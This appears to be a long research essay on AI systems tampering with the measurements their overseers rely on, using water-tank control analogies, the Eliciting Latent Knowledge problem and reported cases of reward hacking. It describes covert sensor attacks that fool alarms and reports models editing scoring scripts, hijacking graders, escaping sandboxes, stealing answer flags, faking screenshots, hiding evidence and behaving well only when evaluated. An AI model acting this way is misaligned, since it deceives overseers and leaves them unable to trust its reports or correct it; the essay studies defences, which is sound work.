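An engineer who fits a model to these records will learn that an order for a metre of water raises the level by a metre. The model predicts every report perfectly, and later tampering of the same kind leaves no residual. If the engineer then installs a fourth gauge that the controller can't reach, it will be the only accurate one. It reads 4 when the model predicts 7, so the alarm system flags it as faulty.

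An engineer who knew the tank's equation would also see that the fourth gauge conflicted with the others, but couldn't tell from the equation alone which was right, because the covert attack matches the physics. On a known tank, however, that match has to be exact. If the controller carelessly added 2 metres to the readings for every metre it ordered, the engineer would notice at once, because the tank's cross-section determines how much a given volume of water raises the level. A model fitted to the records would learn that each order has twice the effect. When all the training data are false, the attacker doesn't need an accurate model of the plant, because the fitted model will match any consistent set of false readings.

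The same thing could happen with the database migrations. Suppose an overseer trains a program to predict what the log should look like after an agent runs certain commands. Suppose also that in every past migration, the agent had made the log show that all records were copied. The program would learn to predict that migrations never lose records. An accurate log showing 200 failed copies would then look like the work of a faulty agent.

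If only some of the records are false, there may be no single linear model that fits them all. The engineer would then know that something is wrong, but would still have to find out which records are false. Shinohara and colleagues mention that the data need not be completely clean if they contain a long enough interval without attacks. For an AI system, this might be a period early in training, before it had learned to tamper. Somebody would have to know when that period ended. And since an untrained system may not do much, its records might not be varied enough to predict the effects of what it does later. The overseer could instead have people check some outcomes independently, which is the purpose of the trusted set mentioned earlier.

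### Which side knows the plant better

An outside attacker who wants to fake believable readings also has to learn the plant. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study how long this takes. For a plant with one state variable, the attacker first watches the true states and the commands for $N$ steps and estimates the coefficient $a$ that carries the state forward. It then takes over the loop, sends harmful commands to the plant, and sends the controller readings from a simulation that uses its estimate $\hat a$:

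$$v(t+1) = \hat a\,v(t) + u(t) + \tilde w(t).$$

Here $v$ is the false reading, $u$ is the command from the controller, and $\tilde w$ is imitation noise. The controller knows the true $a$, so its residual is

$$v(t+1) - a\,v(t) - u(t) = \tilde w(t) + (\hat a - a)\,v(t).$$

The attacker's error in modelling the plant, $\hat a - a$, therefore increases the average squared residual. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $P$ is the average square of the false readings, this average rises from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + (\hat a - a)^2 P$. An alarm that tolerates a deviation of $\delta$ from $\sigma^2$ will miss the attack in the long run if $|\hat a - a|$ is less than $\sqrt{\delta/P}$.

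Khojasteh and colleagues prove that an attacker who estimates $a$ by ordinary least squares succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta/P)^{N/2}}.$$

With $\delta/P = 0.11$, as in one of their examples, this is about 30% after 20 steps of watching, 85% after 50 and 99% after 100. In another simulation, an attacker who had watched for eight steps did better than one who recorded 20 steps and replayed them.

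They also prove an upper limit on success, which holds for any learning method. Suppose the attacker initially knows only that $a$ is somewhere between $-R$ and $R$, with every value equally likely. If its observations reveal $I$ bits of information about $a$, its chance of success is at most

$$\frac{I + 1}{\log_2\!\left(R/\sqrt{\delta/P}\right)},$$

provided that $R$ is larger than $\sqrt{\delta/P}$. The denominator measures how much the attacker has to narrow the range before its simulation is good enough. The limit can be loose. With $R = 0.9$ and the same tolerance, it is already 69% before the attacker has observed anything.

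A watermark doesn't help here, because this attacker sees the commands. The controller can instead add a signal that makes the plant harder to learn. Random signals lowered the attacker's success in simulations, but Khojasteh and colleagues warn that a strong signal can make some attackers learn faster. A strong signal moves the plant more, which gives the attacker more to learn from. Persistent excitation makes an engineer's recording useful for the same reason.

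This defence depends on the controller knowing the plant better than the attacker does. Khojasteh and colleagues justify that assumption by pointing out that the controller has had much longer to learn the plant. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a follow-up, makes the same assumption for the same reason. It also derives matching bounds on how long such a deception can be expected to last.

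With an AI system, the agent may have the advantage instead. An agent that wrote the migration program may know which errors appear in the log, while the overseer sees only the log. If developers trained the agent on many similar tasks, it has also had much longer to learn how such systems behave than an overseer who reviews a few of the results. How often AI systems know their environments better than their overseers do is an empirical question, but the guarantee can't depend on the assumption that they don't.

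A small error in the overseer's model can make honest readings look worse than false ones. Suppose the tank leaks a twentieth of its water every hour, and the controller knows this but the overseer doesn't. At 4 metres, each hour's honest reading is 20 centimetres below the overseer's prediction, while false readings calculated from the overseer's equation match it. If the overseer widens the alarm limit to 20 centimetres to stop the false alarms, a dishonest controller can use that whole margin to hide its tampering.

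### What known physics contributed

The physics of a tank provides an accurate prediction of the next reading. It also provides linearity, a conservation law, a plant that stays the same over time, and limits on the error in situations nobody has recorded. Learned models have partial substitutes for some of these.

Linearity made it possible to predict what happens at 4 metres from four hours of records between 2 and 3 metres. The same records can also lead to the prediction that a tank at 5.5 metres will reach 6.5 if the controller orders another metre. But if the rim is at 6 metres, the tank will overflow. An engineer knows about the rim from looking at the tank, but the records don't show it.

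Yan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the Hankel-matrix result to several special classes of nonlinear plant. Khojasteh and colleagues consider an attacker who uses Gaussian processes to learn a nonlinear plant with one state variable. This method predicts an unknown function from examples and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Those estimates are only as reliable as the method's assumption about how smoothly the function varies, and the tank's behaviour changes abruptly at the rim. The 2025 and 2026 guarantees described above, for recovery, the security index and repairing poisoned records, all apply to linear plants.

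Under the conservation law, the amount of water in the tank can change only by what flows in and out. This law gave the operator in the first example a reason to distrust the frozen gauge, and it was true whatever the old records contained. An engineer can build such a law into a learned model and fit only the unknown parts, such as the size of a leak. This also reduces the damage from poisoned data. Knowing that all three gauges measure the level in metres would alone have exposed gauge 3 in the table of false records.

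Databases have similar rules. After a migration, every original record should be either in the new database or on a list of failures, and an overseer can check this without learning anything from past migrations. But software enforces a database's rules, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to change that software, whereas no command to a pump can create water. The overseer therefore has to keep both the checking program and a list of the original records out of the agent's reach.

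A tank also behaves the same way this year as it did last year, apart from slow changes such as a growing leak. Gadginmath and colleagues assume something similar when they use past experiments to decide what a normal run looks like. Software, however, may change with every update, and developers may retrain the agent, so that it does things no earlier version did.

Regularly refitting the model to recent data corrects for ordinary changes in the plant, but it may also let an adversary move the model. The adversary can keep each week's false readings within the alarm limit of the current model's predictions. If the engineer then refits the model to those readings, its error can grow from week to week. This resembles the attack in which small residuals slowly pushed the water level estimate a metre too high, except that here the error is in the model. Keeping some old, independently checked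 records as a fixed reference would limit the drift, although genuine changes to the plant would eventually make them out of date.

Error limits that hold outside the recorded conditions are the hardest to replace, and the set-based estimator of Niazi and colleagues depends on them. It predicts a set of possible states using the plant's known equation and the largest possible disturbance, so the set is certain to contain the true state even if the controller has just given an untried command. An attacker can influence this prediction only through the previous step's estimate.

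A learned model could be used in the same way if somebody could guarantee a limit on its error. The estimator would then treat the error as an additional disturbance. But testing a model on past data only shows its error on similar data, so it can't provide that guarantee. Gadginmath and colleagues prove that the error in the directly estimated $S$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is now the number of past experiments, so four times as many experiments roughly halve it. Their bound is for a stable linear plant whose experiments all had random inputs from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a controller that deliberately does something unusual.

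An AI system that tampers with its measurements may well produce unusual situations, since it chooses its own actions. If nearly all the migrations in the training data succeeded, the overseer's model was trained on few examples of a server that has lost half its records, which is the case the overseer most needs to recognise.

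## Estimating an outcome that is not a variable in the model

An overseer with a learned model that predicted every reading correctly, even on a server that had lost half its records, might still be unable to tell from the model whether the records were there. An engineer's equations for a tank include the water level as a named variable. A model fitted to readings also has state variables, but nobody has chosen what they stand for.

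### Two tanks with the same readings

Suppose a tank leaks a tenth of its water every hour, and its gauge reads 3 metres too high. The state consists of the level $h$ and the gauge error $b$:

$$x = \begin{bmatrix} h \\ b \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the level starts at 4 metres, the hourly readings are 7, 6.6 and 6.24.

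A second tank has an accurate gauge and a pipe to a lake whose surface is always at 3 metres. Every hour, the tank's level $p$ moves a tenth of the way towards the lake's level $q$:

$$x' = \begin{bmatrix} p \\ q \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C' = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If this level starts at 7 metres, the readings are again 7, 6.6 and 6.24. Running the pump doesn't help tell the tanks apart, because an extra metre of water raises the reading by a metre in either tank.

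Mathematically, these are the same model in different coordinates. Setting $p = h + b$ and $q = b$ turns the first into the second. In general, any invertible matrix $T$ gives another model with the same readings:

$$x' = Tx, \quad A' = TAT^{-1}, \quad B' = TB, \quad C' = CT^{-1}, \quad \text{so} \quad C'x' = CT^{-1}Tx = Cx.$$

A standard theorem about linear systems also shows that two models with the same readings in every run differ only by such a $T$, provided that neither has more variables than it needs. Readings alone therefore can't determine $T$. Hankel-matrix methods don't require choosing a $T$, but only because they predict just the readings, not the variables that produce them.

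The choice matters for estimating how much water there is, because the level is 4 metres in the first tank and 7 in the second. An engineer could settle the question by looking for the lake. An overseer who has only the fitted model may suspect that the level is some weighted sum of the two state variables, but can't work out the weights from the model's predictions, even if they are perfect.

### An outcome that affects no reading

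The fitted state in that example contains the first tank's level, since $h = p - q$. Tampering can also remove the level from the model. Suppose a hijacked controller displays the level $v$ of a simulated tank, so that $y = v$ whatever the real level $h$ is. A model with the single variable $v$ predicts the readings perfectly. The readings are the same whether the real tank is full or empty, and no change of coordinates can recover $h$, because the model doesn't contain it.

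Control engineers call a model minimal if no model with fewer state variables gives the same readings. A minimal model leaves out everything that never affects a reading. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) use a more general version of this idea, the causal state, which is the smallest summary of the past that a model needs to predict optimally. They note that the causal state may not match the state of the simulator that produced the data.

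A neural network may learn about the real outcome from other data, or keep information it doesn't need for prediction. But it can predict measurements accurately without representing an outcome that affects none of them.

Even when the outcome affects the measurements, a network may not use it in the expected way. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks to predict views of a simulated scene in which two discs move at constant velocity. Each view is a line of 128 pixels, and the scene's state is eight numbers, the positions and velocities of both discs. They also trained probes, small models that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the state well, but when the researchers used them to alter the internal activity as if a disc had moved, the predicted view didn't change as it should have. The network appeared to work by shifting recent views and refining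 a picture of the next one. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the network's predictions depend on the quantity the probe reads.

### The vault and its two reporters

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a predictor to report facts that it has learned but that its predictions don't show. In their example, an AI system operates the many machines in a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a highly rated one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Roger and colleagues later turned this example into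 short programs.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they were confident of the answer, hoping it would also answer correctly in cases they couldn't judge.

At least two reporters would get every training question right. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both use networks of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into the human's variables. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to calculate what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters give different answers when a fake diamond would fool a person.

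The leaking tank shows this ambiguity in numbers. Suppose a predictor has learned the coordinates $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is the gauge reading and $q$ is the gauge error, and a reporter estimates the level as

$$w_1 p + w_2 q.$$

The overseer made sure the gauge was accurate in every training case, so $q$ was always 0 and the level was always $p$. Training therefore fixes $w_1$ at 1 but does not determine $w_2$. A reporter with $w_2 = -1$ is the direct translator, because it subtracts the gauge error. One with $w_2 = 0$ repeats the gauge reading, as a person who trusted the gauge would. When the gauge shows 7 metres and the level is 4, the first reporter answers 4 and the second answers 7.

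Many training methods favour small weights when more than one set of weights fits the data. Here they would choose $w_2 = 0$, the wrong reporter. If the predictor had learned the coordinates $h$ and $b$ instead, the correct weights would be 1 and 0, and the weights that repeat the gauge would be 1 and 1, so the same methods would choose the correct reporter. Which reporter they choose therefore depends on $T$, which the readings can't determine.

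*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is general for agents that answer questions and receive feedback from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the agent will report its own judgement, but it doesn't show how likely the agent is to simulate the evaluator instead.

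### The premises

The case for eliciting knowledge from a predictor combines five premises:

1. Some actions produce good measurements and a bad outcome, and people can't tell this from the measurements.
2. A predictor can learn to predict the measurements accurately even in those cases.
3. To do so, it has to represent the real outcome, or at least the tampering.
4. Somebody could translate what it represents into an answer to the overseer's question.
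5. Overseers can check answers only in cases they understand, where both reporters agree.

The first and last are enough to show that training on checked answers may produce a reporter that misses tampering. The other three are reasons to think a better reporter would have something to report.

An overseer might respond to the first premise by installing more sensors or sending somebody to look inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool every one. They treat a visiting inspector as another sensor. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

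The most contested step is the claim that an accurate predictor knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must work out that the camera will stop showing the room in order to predict what it will show afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some supporting evidence from language models. These models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns related to truth in their internal activity without using labelled examples.

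A predictor can represent the tampering without representing the outcome. If a robber makes a camera pointed at a diamond play a fixed recording indefinitely, the recording determines all later footage, so the predictor can stop tracking the diamond and still predict the footage just as accurately.

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they look for a fact that has observable effects and matters to the predictor's accuracy, and for a feature of the predictor's calculations that improves its predictions by tracking that fact. The diamond's location may no longer meet these criteria once the recording starts.

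The overseer could instead ask whether the footage comes from the camera. The predictor needs the answer to predict when the recording will start, and people can reject the plan without knowing where the diamond went. However, if the display had shown recordings in every training example, there would be no change to predict, and the predictor might represent neither the source of the footage nor the location of the diamond. The same problem arose for the tank with no accurate records.

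The translation step may also fail. *ARC's first technical report*, an announcement by the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. This mapping is easy if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, because a reporter can then search those points for the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues also give a harder example, in which people think that miasma (bad air) causes flu but, in the predictor's model, viruses cause it. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should probably answer that there was miasma, since people use that word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If somebody poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong, although the symptoms might look the same. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables, but they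 ask what an honest answer would mean if the agent's model had no variable for the question.

Christiano and colleagues point out that automatically matching states that behave alike in the two models would pair a vault where tampering has hidden a theft with one where the diamond is safe, because the footage is the same in both.

As for the last premise, an overseer could look for training cases where the reporters disagree. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the vault in a way that fools other people who watch the footage, then label the footage correctly. Training on such labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the fooled viewers, but not one that simulates a person who checks for every trick people know. The second reporter would still miss a trick that only the AI system understands.

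Developers could also select reporters by something other than their answers. A preference for simple reporters might help, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary. But if the predictor's model is large enough, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake. However, a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

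These counterexamples show that a method can fail, which rules it out for researchers who want one that works however the predictor computes its predictions. They don't show that it would usually fail in practice. Some researchers avoid translation and flag unusual internal activity instead, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks it tested.

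### A diamond, a program and a satisfied user

If a robber swaps the diamond for a glass copy, the premise that the predictor contains the relevant information is plausible. The footage now depends on the copy, so the predictor has to represent what is on the pedestal and probably how it got there. It is also clear that the diamond is no longer in the room. Christiano and colleagues set aside cases where this is unclear, such as a robber who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years.

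An incorrect program can pass its tests without any tampering. The function that doubles its first argument, for example, passed the tests for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A predictor that only forecasts test results has to calculate those two outputs, 2 and 4, but not the output for 3 + 5, where the function returns 6 instead of 8. Whether the function always adds correctly is well defined, but the test results don't depend on it, just as the hijacked tank's display didn't depend on the real level.

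Unlike the operator of that tank, the predictor has the code and could use it to work out whether the program is correct. This is easy for a function that doubles a number, but for a long program it may be much harder than predicting a few test results. No algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it always gives the right output. If the training data also included bug reports from later users, correctness would affect the measurements, so representing it could improve the predictions.

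An honest reporter could still be wrong about the program. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's model. If 90% of the programs that pass these tests are correct, and the agent knows nothing else about the doubling function, its honest answer is that the function is correct. They prove that an agent's honest answers are true if it is capable enough and has enough information. Secure state estimation recovers the true state when its conditions hold, whereas an honest reporter gives only the predictor's best guess.

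A correct report is harder to define when the question is whether a chatbot helped its user. Suppose the chatbot advises somebody to leave a job. The user gives the advice five stars, earns less the following year, is happier for a while and later regrets the decision. A predictor might represent all of this accurately, and a direct translator might report it, but the overseer would still have to decide how much each of these outcomes should count. Somebody with a measuring stick could have found the correct values of the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the tank, but no measurement can reveal the correct weights for "helped" if nobody has decided what the word should mean.

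Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. They think this may be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe, those people can work out the harder questions later. The chatbot's overseer could ask narrow questions, such as whether the user or the chatbot submitted the rating. But suppose the chatbot earned its five stars partly by flattering the user. The user submitted the rating and meant it, and people who knew everything about the conversation might still disagree about whether the flattery was tampering or part of the help.

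## Recorded tampering by AI systems, checked against the assumptions

Published figures on tampering also depend on what their publishers count as tampering. Most are rates of reward hacking or cheating, terms that cover specification gaming as well as reward tampering. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in November 2025 that it counts a solution as cheating if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the task. Under this rule, a cheating rate is only an upper limit on how often a system tampered with a measurement.

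### Models trained where cheating paid

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues deliberately trained language models on tasks with scoring that was easy to game. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) summarises their finding that what the models learned could generalise from sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) to more serious gaming. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tampered directly with their reward in under 1% of runs in environments they hadn't trained on, and that retraining didn't eliminate the tampering. The models changed how their own reward was calculated, but the researchers could still see and count the changes.

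Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning in November 2025. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), learning to reward hack greatly increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Disrupting monitors is the most worrying of these behaviours for an overseer, because a monitor is an additional sensor, and a system that has learned to falsify one score may be more likely to attack the other sensors.

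Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce without Anthropic's work to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked other systems to steal an answer key and tried to hijack the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

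In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, the model openly expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But it appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving. Unlike the Volkswagen software, which behaved well only during tests, this model behaved badly only when it detected a score to gain, so an audit that offers no such score could easily miss the problem.

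### Findings by outside researchers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered cheating while measuring how capable a model was. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the estimate depended on how it scored the cheating:

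| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it gives no percentage. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also noted, based partly on incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model concealed misbehaviour. In some of those incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

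METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, but METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents a simpler opportunity to cheat. The agents, based on two small language models, had to improve machine-learning programs for three tasks, such as predicting credit risk. They could edit any file in their workspace, including the script that reported the program's accuracy. Nobody told them to tamper with that script, but they changed or tried to change it in half of the episodes. The rate was the same for both language models, but it combined results from two agent designs, so one design might always have edited the script while the other never did.

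Atinafu and Cohen compared the reported accuracy with the accuracy calculated by a reference program. Episodes with tampering stood out because the reported figure was too high. A log of edited files also showed what the agents had done. When the researchers ran an untouched copy of the scoring code from outside the workspace, no agent could affect its score by editing the script. Running the outside copy increased the typical running time by 25 to 31%.

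Scripted attacks also tested the defences. Protecting the scoring code didn't stop a scripted agent from training on the test answers, and blocking access to those answers didn't stop it from editing the scoring code. The agents that chose their own actions never tried to read the test answers.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 25 involved both deception and going beyond the task, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR research in which 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot as proof that it had finished.

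METR used some unpublished information from AI companies for this work. Of the 44 incidents, 24 come from public sources, mostly Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The other 20 come from METR's own evaluations and from companies that shared them anonymously. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

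### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must break into a computer system and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI chose very difficult problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the agent had no permission to look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

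A flag is somewhat like an authenticated reading in that an agent can't guess it. But a correct flag proves only that the agent found it somewhere. An agent that steals the planted flag is like the intruder who puts a bucket of water under the float gauge, because the grader reads the flag correctly but the assigned target is still secure.

OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. It also reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes monitoring harder.

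The same system card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent produced the measurements itself, so it did not have to compromise a separate sensor. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. In 50.6% of samples at maximum effort across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates of misbehaviour give little evidence about the model's alignment.

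Anthropic has tested its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told them not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. Any reported success in such a test must be false, so the overseer needs no second sensor, just as an operator who already knew a tank's level would not need one to spot a false reading. This check works only for problems that someone has deliberately made impossible.

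### The cases against the four premises

The best-documented cases compare with the four premises as follows.

| Case | Bounded compromise | Honest controller | Known plant | Defined state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues, models altering their reward | Held: researchers could still see the changes | Failed | Held: researchers designed the tasks | Held |
| Qi and colleagues, attacks on the grader | Held: the chain of thought revealed the aim | Failed | Mostly held: the tests were simulations | Held |
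| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Held in the cases METR detected | Failed | Failed where the model exploited bugs in the tests | Doubtful: three scoring rules gave three results |
| Atinafu and Cohen, edited scoring scripts | Held if a reference copy was out of reach | Failed | Mostly held: the tasks were small and fixed | Held: accuracy on a fixed set of examples |
| OpenAI, planted flag | Held: OpenAI could watch the planted services | Failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not observed for Astra | Mostly held: OpenAI planted the weakness | Held |

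The honest-controller premise fails most clearly, because the system that did the task also did the tampering. The recovery proof also requires an accurate record of inputs, but in these tests software outside the agent's control could keep one. An overseer who relies on the agent's own account of its work has no assurance that the record is accurate.

Researchers mostly knew the plant because they had built small environments and often added the weakness themselves. METR's tasks are closer to ordinary software work, and the model found weaknesses in them that the task designers hadn't removed. An overseer who doesn't know about a bug can't predict what a command that exploits it will do.

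METR's results also show that a quantity can seem precise but be poorly defined. A model that solves a task by finding the hidden answer has shown some ability, but not the one METR wanted to measure. The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, and no additional sensor could determine which rule is right.

### False sensors, stolen answers and covert attacks

Most recorded tampering looks more like a single false gauge than a covert attack. An agent changes the script that reports its score but leaves the log of edited files and the original script unchanged. Comparing the score with either one exposes the change. According to Secure AI Now, one agent in METR's research designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid checks for altered files. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively erased the evidence from its logs.

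Redundancy helped in these cases because researchers compared a suspicious score with a source they already trusted, instead of taking a majority vote. An engineer would use the gauge in the locked cabinet the same way. Extra checks that read the edited script's output would not have helped, as with the five checks that relied on one log file.

Adding sensors may not reveal that an AI retrieved an answer instead of working it out. Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to solve software problems. Another AI model reviewed the runs and classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known answer. A retrieved answer can be correct, so it would pass every test of the software without any tampering with the tests. Only a record of the agent's actions would show where the answer came from.

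None of the documented cases is a covert attack, in which an agent corrects every reading that could expose its actions. The agents usually hid only some of the evidence. The fake screenshot, for example, could mislead a user but not someone who read the log.

### The tampering nobody recorded

The published record would look much the same if complete tampering, which makes every reading falsely show success, were common. Suppose AI systems tamper with their measurements in 1,000 runs. In 900, at least one check stays accurate, and overseers catch 800 of these. In the other 100, the tampering is complete and nobody notices. The published record then contains 800 cases, all of incomplete tampering. It would contain the same 800 cases if there were no complete ones or 5,000.

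Even incomplete cases can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic searched its transcripts for security tests in which its models had unintended internet access, but missed some. It found these in August 2026 while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and through them learned of an incident from January. It then broadened its search to about 481 million transcripts. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

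Published cases may understate how completely AI systems can tamper, and they may also overstate how often it happens. Uuk and colleagues note that their review probably includes too many striking positive findings, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

A decline in recorded cases would be just as hard to interpret. METR is somewhat reassured that people noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggests that they would also notice more serious problems. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

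Tests whose outcome is known in advance reduce this uncertainty. If a coding problem is impossible, any reported success is false, even if it passes every ordinary check. Comparison with a reference program can likewise expose a falsified accuracy score. But a system that recognises such tests could behave well in them and tamper only when nobody knows the true outcome.

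## What detection of measurement tampering assumes instead

Even when nobody knows whether a task succeeded, an overseer can train a model to predict the measurements and examine how it makes its predictions. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether this can expose tampering. Their methods don't assume a limit on false sensors, an honest controller, a known plant or a named state variable. They make other assumptions, some of which later experiments have tested.

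### Real and fake positives

Each example in the datasets has a text $x$ that describes actions, several yes-or-no measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and a yes-or-no label $y$ for whether the outcome really occurred. In the trusted set, every measurement equals $y$. The untrusted set covers harder cases and includes tampering. The researchers withhold its labels from the methods and use them for scoring.

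Roger and colleagues compare the trusted set with the work an AI system does while it is still imitating people, when its developers can follow its actions. Its work after reinforcement learning belongs in the untrusted set.

A detection method has to distinguish the vault theft described earlier (program 2) from a program that leaves the diamond in place (program 1). The vault is a list of items. A protector acts first, and then a robber removes the last item.

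| Step | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Diamond | Diamond |
| Protector | Adds shiny glass at the end | Puts a hard rock at the front and rewrites two checks |
| Robber removes the last item | The glass is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Shine check | 5, from the diamond | 5, whatever is in the vault |
| Hardness check | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rock |
| Text description | Lists a diamond | Lists a diamond, whatever is in the vault |

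All three measurements are positive for both programs. Program 1 is a real positive, because the diamond is still there, and program 2 is a fake positive.

The methods start from a language model fine-tuned to predict the measurements on both sets. An accurate predictor forecasts three positive measurements for each program. The task is to turn this predictor into a classifier that scores program 1 higher than program 2, without using any labelled fake positives.

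Roger and colleagues measure success by the Real vs Fake AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen fake one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{real}}) > s(x_{\text{fake}})\big).$$

If three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the real positive outscores the fake one in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Examples with a negative measurement don't count, because the overseer can already see that something is wrong.

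### The four datasets

The vault programs combine actions from 105 templates, of which 29 are easy and never lead to tampering. For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's answers about what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. The label is GPT-4's answer about whether the account really holds the money. Even the honest plans in these stories often involve hacking or forgery, so suspicious words alone don't reveal tampering.

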